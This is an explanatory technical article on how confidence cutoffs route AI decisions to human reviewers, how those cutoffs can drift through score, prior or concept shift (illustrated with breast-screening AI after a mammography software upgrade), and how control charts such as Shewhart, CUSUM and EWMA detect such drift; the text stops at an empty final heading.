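# Detecting Drift in the Confidence Thresholds That Decide When AI Systems Consult Humans

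## How a confidence cutoff decides which cases people see

Many AI systems use a confidence score to decide which cases to send to a person. The score, usually between 0 and 1, expresses how likely the system's answer is to be right. If the score is at or above a cutoff called the confidence threshold, the system acts alone. If it is below, the case goes to a person. Microsoft's documentation for its content-extraction software gives a typical example, in which an invoice goes to manual review if the score for its total is below 0.80. Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction, and they call passing a case to a person deferral.

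A cutoff that works at launch can stop working later. Someone may change it, the distribution of scores may shift, or a score of 0.90 may come to mean a different chance of error. Factories have long used control charts to detect such changes. These charts plot a measurement over time, with limits that separate ordinary variation from a real change, and they can also be used to monitor a cutoff. What to monitor depends on what a working cutoff does.

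### Coverage, risk and calibration

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One gives the answer and the other gives the score $s$. For a cutoff $t$, the system returns its answer when $s \ge t$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides automatically, and the deferral rate is the rest:

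$$\text{coverage} = P(s \ge t), \qquad \text{deferral rate} = P(s < t) = 1 - \text{coverage}$$

The error rate among the automatic decisions is the selective risk:

$$\text{selective risk} = P(\text{wrong} \mid s \ge t)$$

The running example is a system that handles 1,000 cases a day with a confidence cutoff of 0.90. It defers 200 cases to people (a deferral rate of 0.20) and decides the other 800 automatically (a coverage of 0.80). Of those 800 decisions, 16 are wrong (a selective risk of 0.02). The operator can read the deferral rate and coverage from the system's log. Selective risk is harder to measure because, by design, nobody reviews the automatic decisions, and the 16 wrong ones look the same as the 784 correct ones.

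Calibration is agreement between the scores and how often the answers turn out right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

If a model is well calibrated, it should be right in 70% of the cases it scores at 0.70. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* stresses that calibration applies to the average over many inputs with the same score, not to any single prediction. To check calibration, an analyst sorts past cases into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps.

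At a calibrated cutoff of 0.90, the expected error rate is 10% only for cases that score exactly 0.90. Most automatic cases score higher, so the overall error rate is lower, at 2% in the example. Rossum, which sells document-processing software, correctly treats its default cutoff of 0.975 as a ceiling of 2.5% errors. That ceiling applies to each extracted value, not to the whole document. An invoice with ten fields that all just clear 0.975 has about a 22% chance of containing at least one mistake, if the mistakes are independent.

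Calibration is also different from ranking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of online fraud detection, where analysts have time to review only a small fraction of purchases, perhaps 5%. If the system always sends them the 5% with the lowest confidence scores, calibration doesn't affect which purchases they see, because only the order of the scores counts. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual recalibration methods stretch or squeeze the scale but rarely change the order. With a fixed cutoff, the scale matters a great deal, because squeezing it changes how many cases fall below 0.90.

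### Chow's rule for placing the cutoff

C. K. Chow, an early researcher on machine recognition, worked out where the cutoff should go by comparing two costs. Let an error cost $C_e$ and a review cost $C_r$, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. If a case has a calibrated score of $p$, deciding it automatically costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average, and sending it to a person costs $C_r$. Deferral is cheaper when

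$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If an error costs 50 and a review costs 5, the cutoff is $1 - 5/50 = 0.90$. A case that scores 0.95 has an expected error cost of 2.5, so a review would cost more than it saves. At 0.80 the expected error cost is 10, so a review is worthwhile. The example system spends 1,000 a day on its 200 reviews and loses 800 to its 16 errors, for a total of 1,800. Reviewing everything would cost 5,000.

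The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it should change with how serious an error is. Microsoft's documentation suggests a lower cutoff for a comments field than for a contract's end date. If a wrong date costs 500 and a review still costs 5, the cutoff for dates is 0.99.

Reviewers are not always right, of course. Suppose the reviewer gets a case wrong with probability $q$, and that a person's error costs as much as the machine's. A review then costs $C_r + qC_e$, and the rule becomes

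$$p < 1 - q - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

Less reliable reviewers should get fewer cases, so the cutoff drops from 0.90 to 0.86 if reviewers err in 4% of cases, and to 0.70 if they err in 20%.

But $q$, the reviewer's chance of error, varies from case to case. A scan too blurred for the machine to read correctly may be too blurred for the reviewer as well. Consider a case with a score of 0.60 that the reviewer would get wrong 35% of the time. Leaving it to the machine costs 20 on average and a review costs 22.5, so the machine should keep the case despite its low score. Another case scores 0.88, and the reviewer would almost never get it wrong ($q = 0.01$). The expected cost is 6 with the machine and 5.5 with a review, so this case should go to the reviewer. No single cutoff on the machine's score handles both cases correctly.

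Learned deferral tries to solve this by training a model to choose who decides. Leitão and colleagues describe the version that Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which a main model and a deferral model train together to minimise

$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1-d_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + d_i\big(\mathbf{1}[r_i \neq y_i] + \gamma\big)\Big].$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if case $i$ goes to the reviewer and 0 if not, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the training loss on the machine's prediction $m_i$. The next term is 1 when the reviewer's answer $r_i$ is wrong, and $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty for asking the reviewer. This is the second form of Chow's rule, with the reviewer's error estimated for each case.

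Leitão and colleagues point out that the method needs a human answer for every training case, while a fraud team normally sees only the purchases the model was unsure about. The main model also stops learning from cases it expects to hand over, so the system performs badly if the analysts are away for a week. A fixed cutoff is cruder, but it can run without a record of human answers, and it is a single number that people can inspect.

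### Where cutoffs are at work in 2026

Document processing is probably the most settled use of confidence cutoffs. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes a large insurer that cut its human review by nearly half with Microsoft's software, which attaches a confidence score to each value it extracts from a form. The score comes from a separate model trained to estimate reliability, because language models tend to be overconfident about their own answers. The team had to calibrate the scores on real, representative documents, and Filcik says that no single cutoff produced the reduction.

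In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns numbers instead of text. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, explains that it takes in text with a set of questions and returns the probability that a statement is true, a probability for each of several options, or a position on a scale. Willison prefers the name "decision models" to the company's "System One models". Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, give the example of a customer who writes in about a double charge. The company needs to know which team should take the message and how urgent it is, and generating a paragraph is an indirect way to find out. Within a month of Jev's release, leaderboards listed more than 100 such models. On 22 October, OpenAI announced the general release of a competing service in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions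 API* (2026).

A decision model's product is a score, and the natural next step is to apply a cutoff to it. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that one early customer, the document-storage company Box, classifies business documents and sends the lower-confidence ones to reviewers. Another, Datadog, scores the risk of commands that an AI agent has written before running them. In *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper*, Cloudflare promotes its own decision model, Clef, for the same kind of check, which takes tens of milliseconds before an agent calls a tool and may result in escalation to a human. A wrong automatic decision here leads to an action that may be impossible to undo. If the loss from that action is a thousand times the loss from a review, Chow's rule puts the cutoff at 0.999. The operator then depends on the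 scores being accurate at the top of the scale, where errors are rare and hard to count.

### Cutoffs that are wrong from the first day

Decision models commonly come with a default cutoff of 0.50 between yes and no. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed people using this default without checking whether it suited their task. In their example, a model that looks for failures gives every real failure a score of 0.40 and every sound case 0.10. A cutoff of 0.30 separates the two perfectly, but the default of 0.50 misses every failure.

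Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested Jev on 37 datasets, including one of 116 prompts, some containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 98% of the time, yet at a cutoff of 0.50 the model flagged only half of the attacks. If human reviewers see only flagged cases, they would not have seen the other half. On a set of unfair contract terms, tuning the cutoffs on 1,000 labelled examples raised the main accuracy measure (micro-F1, which balances missed cases against false flags) from 0.50 to 0.75.

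A cutoff of 0.50 is even harder to justify for deferral. Under Chow's rule, it is right only when a review costs half as much as an error. On a yes/no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.50, so a system with this cutoff never defers.

Jev's documentation defines confidence for a question with $K$ options as $(K p_{\max} - 1)/(K - 1)$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely option. A confidence of 0.90 therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.95 with two options and 0.91 with ten. If an operator uses Chow's rule to derive a probability cutoff of 0.90 and applies it to the confidence field of a two-option question, the system will send people cases with probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95 that they did not need to see.

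A cutoff chosen for one model is not safe to reuse with another. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compared decision models on the choices that agents face and found far larger differences in calibration than in accuracy. Clef was right 76% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.66. Probabilities read out of Gemma, an ordinary language model, gave an accuracy of 79% and a mean confidence of 0.98. Their accuracy is similar, but a cutoff of 0.90 would send people a large share of Clef's decisions and hardly any of Gemma's. Cloudflare advertises that customers can switch from Jev to Clef by changing the address and the model name, but this leaves the old cutoff in their code. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) advises customers to set a cutoff for each field and recalibrate the cutoffs whenever they change models.

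The same model can also need a different cutoff for a different task. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, applied a cutoff of 0.90 to Jev on two sets of medical questions:

| | Specialty examination (Spanish) | Diagnostic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 172 | 52 |
| Kept at a cutoff of 0.90 | 76% | 25% |
| Kept answers that were right | 98.5% | 84.6% |

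Selective risk was about ten times higher on the diagnostic cases, even though the system deferred three quarters of them. The second column is based on 13 kept answers, two of them wrong, so the exact rate is very uncertain. But over all 52 cases, Jev's mean probability was 0.66 and its accuracy was 50%, which also suggests a higher risk. The 52 were also the easier part of the set, because their options included the correct diagnosis, while those for another 18 cases did not.

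The remedy is to test the cutoff on labelled cases from the actual task. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed. If the true selective risk is 5%, an operator needs 179 labelled cases from above the cutoff to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the risk is no more than 10%. That is less than a quarter of a day's automatic decisions in the running example. Showing this for fifty groups at once, such as fifty tools or document types, takes 450 cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true risk is 9%. Separate checks are worth doing where an operator can label enough cases, because a cutoff that is safe on average may be unsafe for one tool or one kind of patient.

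### Too few cases or too many

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that in systems that escalate by confidence, overconfident models fail silently on hard cases and underconfident models waste expensive capacity on easy ones. When that capacity is people, miscalibration does harm beyond this waste.

Suppose the example system becomes overconfident and defers 50 cases a day instead of 200. The other 150 now go through automatically, and if one in five is wrong, daily errors rise from 16 to 46. This looks like progress on the operator's dashboard because coverage has risen from 80% to 95%, spending on reviews has fallen by three quarters, and the extra errors are in cases that nobody reviews.

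Now suppose the confidence scores fall and the system defers 600 cases a day. The team has enough time for 200, so each case gets a third of the attention it used to, and the difficult cases are mixed in with 400 that the system would nearly always have got right. If rushing makes the reviewers get one case in ten wrong, the 600 reviews produce 60 wrong decisions a day, and the cost of each review rises from 5 to 10 once those mistakes are counted.

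## What can change: the cutoff, the scores, the correct answers

Both of these failures change the deferral rate, so an operator can see them in the log. Other failures leave the deferral rate alone. Let $f(s)$ be the distribution of scores and $r(s)$ the chance that an answer with score $s$ is wrong. With a cutoff $t$,

$$\text{deferral rate} = \int_0^t f(s)\,ds, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\int_t^1 r(s)\,f(s)\,ds}{\int_t^1 f(s)\,ds}.$$

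The deferral rate depends only on the cutoff and the distribution of scores. Selective risk also depends on $r(s)$, which can't be measured without the correct answers. In a perfectly calibrated system $r(s) = 1 - s$, but the log doesn't show whether this still holds.

### Four changes and their effects

Suppose someone lowers the cutoff in the running example from 0.90 to 0.80. Of the 200 cases that used to go to people, 120 score between 0.80 and 0.90, and the system now decides these. If it gets one in eight of them wrong, daily errors rise from 16 to 31 and selective risk from 2.0% to 3.4%. The distribution of scores doesn't change, so a monitor that looks only at scores can't detect the new cutoff. Comparing each case's score with whether the system or a person decided it does reveal the change, because under a cutoff of 0.90 a case that scored 0.85 should have gone to a person. This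 check works for accidental changes, but deliberate ones raise further problems that a later section covers.

In pure score drift, the scores change while the cutoff stays at 0.90. Suppose a batch of blurred scans arrives, and 350 cases a day fall below the cutoff instead of 200. If each score still means the same chance of error, and the 650 automatic cases have the same mix of scores as before, 13 of them are wrong and selective risk stays at 2%. Score drift often starts with covariate shift, which *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes as a change in the inputs but not in the right answer for any given input. The paper's example is a model that learned from elderly patients and now sees younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic.

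The mix of correct answers can change too. In a prior shift, one answer becomes more common, but the cases with that answer look the same as ever. Guan and colleagues describe a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20% do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. At every score, the odds of sepsis grow by a factor of

$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.10/0.90} = 2.25.$$

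When the model rates a patient as 90% likely to be free of sepsis, the true probability in the second hospital is 80%, so the chance of error at the cutoff has doubled from 10% to 20% for patients the model clears. For patients it diagnoses with sepsis, a 90% rating now means about 95%, so the chance of error has fallen to about 5%.

A prior shift therefore changes both $f(s)$ and $r(s)$. Suppose the example system screens purchases, and 100 of each day's 1,000 are fraudulent. It defers 65 of these and wrongly passes 7. Of the 900 honest purchases, it defers 135 and wrongly blocks 9. If fraud doubles to 200 of the 1,000, deferrals rise from 200 to 250, and 22 of the 750 automatic decisions are wrong (2.9%, up from 2%). This change is visible in the scores, but it looks just like a harder caseload. If the system were equally unsure about fraudulent and honest purchases, the deferral rate wouldn't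 change.

Finally, the correct answers can change while the inputs and scores stay the same. This is called conditional shift or, among machine-learning researchers, concept shift. For instance, the same test results may lead to a different diagnosis under new clinical guidelines. If the chance of error doubles at every score, the example system still defers 200 cases, but 32 of its 800 automatic decisions are wrong.

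| Change in the example | Deferral rate (was 20%) | Selective risk (was 2.0%) | Do scores alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff lowered to 0.80 | 8% | 3.4% | No, but scores compared with decisions do |
| Score drift from harder cases | 35% | 2.0% | Yes |
| Prior shift: fraud doubles | 25% | 2.9% | Usually, but not the cause |
| Conditional shift: errors double at every score | 20% | 4.0% | No |

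The deferral rate changes most in the row where selective risk stays the same, and it doesn't change in the row where selective risk is highest. Each change can also happen in the opposite direction, for example when the caseload gets easier.

In practice, these changes happen together. Guan and colleagues cite research on how seven models for predicting acute kidney injury performed over nine years. The models kept ranking patients about equally well, but their calibration got worse because both the injury's frequency and its relation to the predictors changed. This kind of decay can affect a fixed cutoff even when the usual measure of ranking still looks good.

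### Updates, harder cases and changes that cancel

Suppose a vendor releases a new version of the model that halves the gap between every score and 1, so that 0.80 becomes 0.90 and 0.90 becomes 0.95. The answers don't change. With the cutoff still at 0.90, the 120 cases that used to score between 0.80 and 0.90 now go through automatically and errors rise to 31, as if someone had lowered the cutoff to 0.80. This is both score drift, because the whole distribution has moved up, and conditional shift, because a score of 0.90 now means a 20% chance of error instead of 10%.

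The cases are still in the same order, so raising the cutoff to 0.95 would restore the old split. But an operator who sees only the scores can't tell whether they are inflated or the new version is better, because a better model should also be more confident and defer less.

Real updates also reorder cases. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI for mammograms, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The share that received the highest risk score barely changed, from 10.1% with the older version to 10.7% with the newer one. But among the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the number with the top score rose from 642 to 689. Among the 200 cancers that came to light between screenings, 23 moved into the top group and 24 dropped out,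 so the number with the top score went from 90 to 89. This update was an improvement overall, but a worse one could have kept the share of top scores just as steady.

When blurred scans make the caseload harder and push deferrals from 200 to 350, the system is working as it should. Under Chow's rule, there is no reason to move the cutoff unless the cost of an error or a review changes. An operator who thinks of 20% as the normal deferral rate may lower the cutoff anyway. If that returns 150 cases to the machine and it gets one in eight of them wrong, errors rise from 13 to about 32 and selective risk doubles to 4%. The operator would have a better reason to lower the cutoff if the team couldn't do 350 reviews properly, because that would raise the cost of each review.

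The same damage can occur when nobody touches the cutoff. Suppose the blurred scans arrive in the same week as the update that halves every stated doubt. The scans push 150 extra cases below 0.90, and the inflated scores lift 150 back above it. The dashboard still shows 200 deferrals, but daily errors have doubled from 16 to 32. A monitor that tracks only the deferral rate cannot catch this. One that tracks the whole score distribution might, because the 200 scores below the cutoff will probably be spread differently from before. Neither monitor would catch a pure conditional shift.

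### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

The clearest real example is a retrospective study, published in 2023, of the breast-screening service in Grampian, north-east Scotland. It led to a live evaluation at the same centre, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). The 2023 study applied Mia, a commercial AI from Kheiron Medical Technologies, to 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1 for suspected cancer and, if the score reaches a cutoff, recommends recalling the woman for more tests. The cutoff therefore governed recall, not deferral to a human, and it affected nobody's care because the study was retrospective.

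Kheiron's preset cutoff for Mia was 0.1117. At that cutoff, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of women across the 45,444 examinations in the final test, while the first human reader recalled 5.4%. Mia still ranked women well. In about 95% of random pairs, a woman whose cancer was found at screening scored higher than a woman without cancer. But nobody had evaluated Mia on this model of mammography machine before, and the preset cutoff was too low for it.

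Kheiron then used 16,204 of the centre's own examinations to derive a new cutoff of 0.2938. At this cutoff, the monthly recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four machines. Data stored with the images explained the jumps, each of which coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% with the new, roughly a threefold rise.

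The women screened after the upgrades are unlikely to have been at higher risk, because the upgrade dates were staggered and the first reader's monthly recall rate did not clearly rise. It was between 3.8% and 6.9% before the upgrades and between 2.5% and 7.9% after them. The scores had risen without a matching rise in cancer, so a given score now presumably meant a lower chance of cancer. This is the inflated-scores case again, but caused by an upgrade to a machine that supplies the images rather than to the AI.

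The remedy was a separate cutoff for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. Few cancers were available from after the upgrades, so Kheiron needed 35 extra cases to set the second one. Together the two cutoffs brought the recall rate on the test examinations down to 13.0%. This fall from 48.3% is a separate result from the threefold rise, which occurred at an unchanged cutoff. It also had a price:

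| | Women recalled (of 45,444) | Cancers flagged (of 303 found at screening) |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset cutoff | 21,929 | 298 |
| Mia, one cutoff per software version | 5,896 | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 261 |

The study covered one product at one centre. Kheiron supplied the cutoffs and two of its employees co-wrote the paper, but academic researchers calculated the results in a computing environment that the company couldn't access. An upgrade elsewhere in the chain tripled the share of cases on one side of a fixed cutoff, and anyone who checked only the AI's version number and the cutoff setting would have found nothing wrong. The same mechanism applies to deferral, but the study can't show how such an upgrade would affect selective risk in a system that defers its uncertain cases.

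### What later screening studies found

The live evaluation covered 10,889 women in 2023. De Vries and colleagues paused all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines while it ran, because of the earlier finding. Kheiron recommended recalibrating first, but time and governance constraints ruled that out, so the team reused cutoffs from the earlier data. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% before. The team suggests that natural variation or a software change between the two studies may explain the increase. Mia had also moved from version 2 to version 3.

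This time the cutoff did help decide when people reviewed images again. If Mia recommended recall and the human readers had not, senior readers reviewed the images. They did this for 1,345 women, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. In such an arrangement, a threefold jump in the AI's recall rate would give the senior readers more cases to review.

A Google system had a similar problem in London. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set its cutoffs on data from around 2016 and tried them at two screening services from late 2023, without affecting care. The AI's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. It still ranked cases as well as before. After about two weeks the team changed the cutoffs, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

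Nobody yet knew which women had cancer, so Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as their guide. That is reasonable if the scores have inflated, but risky if the caseload has changed. They think several things had changed, including the machines, the habits of the human readers and the mix of cases. Cancer was also more common among the women screened after the adjustment than before it. The machines probably explain much of the change, because in the team's older data the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those screened on its predecessor.

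Upgrades like the one in Grampian are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 498 machines across the UK and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model. An AI that serves several hospitals may therefore need several cutoffs at once, each chosen using local data. The developer used 10,000 cases per centre to choose the cutoff for *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a 2026 study at two English centres.

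Sometimes a new cutoff isn't enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that scores mammograms from 0 to 100 on three makes of machine in a Swiss programme. The best single cutoff, 23, flagged 23.5% of examinations from Siemens machines but only 5.0% from Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images. The best cutoff for Philips alone, 16, still missed 8 of the 33, while the best for Siemens alone, 37, missed 4 of 62. Blum and colleagues chose these cutoffs on the same data they tested them on, which if anything makes the results look better than they should. Too many cancers on the Philips images scored lower than healthy cases, which changing the cutoff can't fix.

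### When scores stop picking out the hard cases

Rabanser and Papernot looked for this loss of ordering in selective classifiers, where the cutoff does govern abstention. They compare a classifier with an ideal one that accepts all its right answers before any of its wrong ones. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy over all cases, the best selective accuracy it could reach at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

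The selective-classification gap is the distance between this ideal and the accuracy the classifier achieves. Suppose a shift leaves the example system right on 70% of its 1,000 cases, and it still defers 200. With perfect ordering, all 200 deferred cases would be errors, leaving 100 errors among the 800 automatic decisions, a selective risk of 12.5%. If the scores carried no information, 240 errors would remain among those 800 decisions, a selective risk of 30%.

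The experiments used three datasets. The simplest was two moons, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents, which Rabanser and Papernot skewed, rotated by 30 degrees or moved sideways after training. The second, CIFAR-10C, contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, damaged in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The third, Camelyon17-WILDS, is used to test cancer detection in tissue images and has a naturally occurring shift, because the test images come from a different hospital than the training images.

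Rabanser and Papernot plot accuracy against coverage. The curves fell further below the ideal as the shift grew stronger, and the images from the other hospital also widened the gap. In their reading, abstention no longer isolated the easy cases, and the classifiers became confidently wrong. Part of the widening is arithmetic, since a classifier that makes more errors has more of them to rank above correct answers. Even so, an operator who holds coverage at 80% through such a shift should expect more errors among the automatic decisions, and those errors will have high scores.

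These shifts changed only the inputs. The correct answers stayed the same, because a blurred photograph of a horse still shows a horse. But many different inputs can receive a score of 0.90, and if blurred photographs replace sharp ones at that score, errors there can become more likely. A harder caseload is therefore as harmless as it looks in the table only if the scores stay accurate on the new cases. Checking that requires labelled examples, as in the controlled-shift experiment by Priye and colleagues described in the section on monitoring errors.

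The curves also compare classifiers at equal coverage, so they don't show what would happen at a fixed cutoff. If confidence falls along with accuracy, a system with a fixed cutoff will avoid some of the extra errors by deferring more cases, and the operator will see the deferral rate rise. If accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, the system will make the extra errors without deferring, and the deferral rate will hardly change.

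## Control charts: false alarms against detection delay

When a change does move the deferral rate, the operator has to tell it apart from chance. The example system defers 20% of its 1,000 daily cases on average, but the share on a given day depends on which cases happen to arrive. If every case has the same 20% chance of deferral, independently of the others, the daily rate has a standard deviation of

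$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{1000}} \approx 0.0126,$$

or 1.26 percentage points. A single day at 18.7% is unremarkable, but two weeks that average 18.7% are very unlikely to be chance.

### Shewhart, CUSUM and the moving average

Walter Shewhart introduced control charts in the 1920s, and the original design is still the simplest. The operator plots each day's rate $x_t$ and investigates when it lies more than three standard deviations from the expected rate $\mu_0$:

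$$|x_t - \mu_0| > 3\sigma.$$

In the example, the alarm limits are 16.2% and 23.8%. An alarm depends only on the current day's rate, so ten consecutive days at 17% would not set one off, even though such a run is practically impossible by chance.

This is good enough for most of the changes in the earlier table. Lowering the cutoff to 0.80 cuts the deferral rate to 8%, and the blurred scans raise it to 35%, both far outside the limits on the first day. When fraud doubles and the rate rises to 25%, about four days in five fall outside the limits. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that, for a given frequency of false alarms, Shewhart's method has the best possible chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

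For smaller changes it helps to combine evidence from several days. E. S. Page's cumulative sum chart of 1954, known as CUSUM, does this by adding up deviations. The operator first expresses each day's rate in standard deviations, $z_t = (x_t - \mu_0)/\sigma$, and then updates two sums, one for rises and one for falls:

$$C^+_t = \max(0,\; C^+_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad C^-_t = \max(0,\; C^-_{t-1} - z_t - k).$$

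Both start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds the alarm limit $h$. Subtracting a small allowance $k$ every day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating.

Suppose $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$, and the true deferral rate falls to 18.7%, one standard deviation below normal. If the next four days come in at 18.9%, 18.2%, 19.4% and 17.8%, the lower sum goes to 0.37, 1.29, 1.27 and 2.51. All four days are well above Shewhart's limit of 16.2%, but the sum is already halfway to an alarm. After the fall, each day adds $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ on average, so the sum should take about ten days to reach 5. Before the fall, each day subtracts 0.5 on average, but the floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative balance that would delay detection of a real change. Whenever a sum returns to zero, earlier days no longer affect it.

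The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, blends each new rate with the previous average:

$$Z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) Z_{t-1}, \qquad Z_0 = \mu_0.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, today's rate has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9% and last week's about 5%. Older days count for less but never drop out completely. Averaging also reduces the noise. The standard deviation of $Z_t$ settles at $\sigma\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, or 0.29 points in the example, which puts the three-sigma limits for the average at 19.1% and 20.9%. After a fall to 18.7%, the average takes about eleven days to reach the lower limit, a delay similar to CUSUM's. With $\lambda = 1$, the EWMA uses only today's rate and becomes Shewhart's chart.

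In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they monitored images fed into medical AI systems. Three-sigma limits worked well for spotting single images of the wrong kind, and CUSUM was better at finding small, persistent shifts.

### How long until an alarm

Two averages describe a chart's performance. The time between false alarms, or in-control average run length, is the average wait for an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average wait between a real change and the alarm.

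For Shewhart's chart, the false-alarm time and the detection delay both follow from the normal distribution. On an ordinary day the rate has a 0.27% chance of landing outside the three-sigma limits, so false alarms come every $1/0.0027 \approx 370$ days on average. After the rate falls by one standard deviation, the lower limit is two standard deviations away instead of three. The daily chance of an alarm rises to 2.28%, and the average delay is 44 days. Actual times vary widely around these averages. A chart that averages 370 days to a false alarm still has an 8% chance of one in its first month.

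The CUSUM calculation is harder because each day's sum depends on the day before. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985. For one of the two sums, the average run length (ARL) until an alarm is

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166,$$

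where $\Delta$ is the average daily change in the sum, ignoring the floor at zero. The 1.166 corrects for the fact that the sum usually overshoots the alarm limit when it crosses. With $h = 5$, $b$ is 6.166. When nothing has changed, $\Delta = -0.5$ and

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{6.166} - 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 938 \text{ days}.$$

There are two sums, and their alarm rates add up:

$$\frac{1}{938} + \frac{1}{938} = \frac{1}{469}.$$

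False alarms therefore come about every 469 days. After the fall to 18.7%, $\Delta$ for the lower sum is $+0.5$ and

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-6.166} + 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 10.3 \text{ days}.$$

The upper sum hardly ever raises an alarm in this case, so it doesn't affect the result. The approximation is good. A table in *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post from the statistical software maker JMP, gives 465 and 10.4.

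The same calculations for larger falls show where CUSUM's advantage ends:

| True deferral rate | Average days to an alarm, Shewhart | Average days to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 370 | 469 |
| 18.7% (one standard deviation lower) | 44 | 10.3 |
| 17.5% (two lower) | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 16.2% (three lower) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

An operator can run both charts, but then gets false alarms from both, about one every 207 days in total. Widening the Shewhart chart's limits from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations brings the interval back to about 385 days, and the wider limits still catch very large changes on the first day.

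Detection delay depends as much on traffic as on the choice of chart. At 4,000 cases a day, the standard deviation is only 0.63 points, so a fall to 18.7% is a shift of two standard deviations, which the CUSUM detects in about four days.

### Choosing the alarm limit

Raising $h$ makes false alarms rarer because chance deviations have to add up to more, but so do the deviations from a real change. For the CUSUM with $k = 0.5$, Siegmund's approximation gives:

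| Alarm limit $h$ | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a fall to 18.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 469 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 1,286 | 12.3 |

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. Their CUSUM, which works on a different scale, has an alarm limit of 2 and detects the rise 60 observations later. A limit of 1 would detect the rise sooner, but it sets off a false alarm at observation 112.

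The best row of the table depends on costs. A false alarm wastes an investigation, and if false alarms are frequent, people stop investigating. The cost of a late detection depends on what caused the change. If the deferral rate falls by 1.3 points because someone nudged the cutoff, the team does 13 fewer reviews a day and saves 65. About one in ten of those 13 cases will be wrong, and those 1.3 errors a day also cost 65. Chow's rule sets the cutoff where the two costs balance, so a small move away from it costs almost nothing.

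The losses are larger if inflated scores caused the fall, so the delay matters mostly because a small fall can be the visible part of a larger fault. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay choose a chart's settings using a cost formula that covers searches for causes that don't exist, the extra losses while a real fault goes unnoticed, and sampling. An operator would have to estimate all of these, and the losses from an unnoticed fault are the hardest to guess in advance.

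### The shortest possible delay

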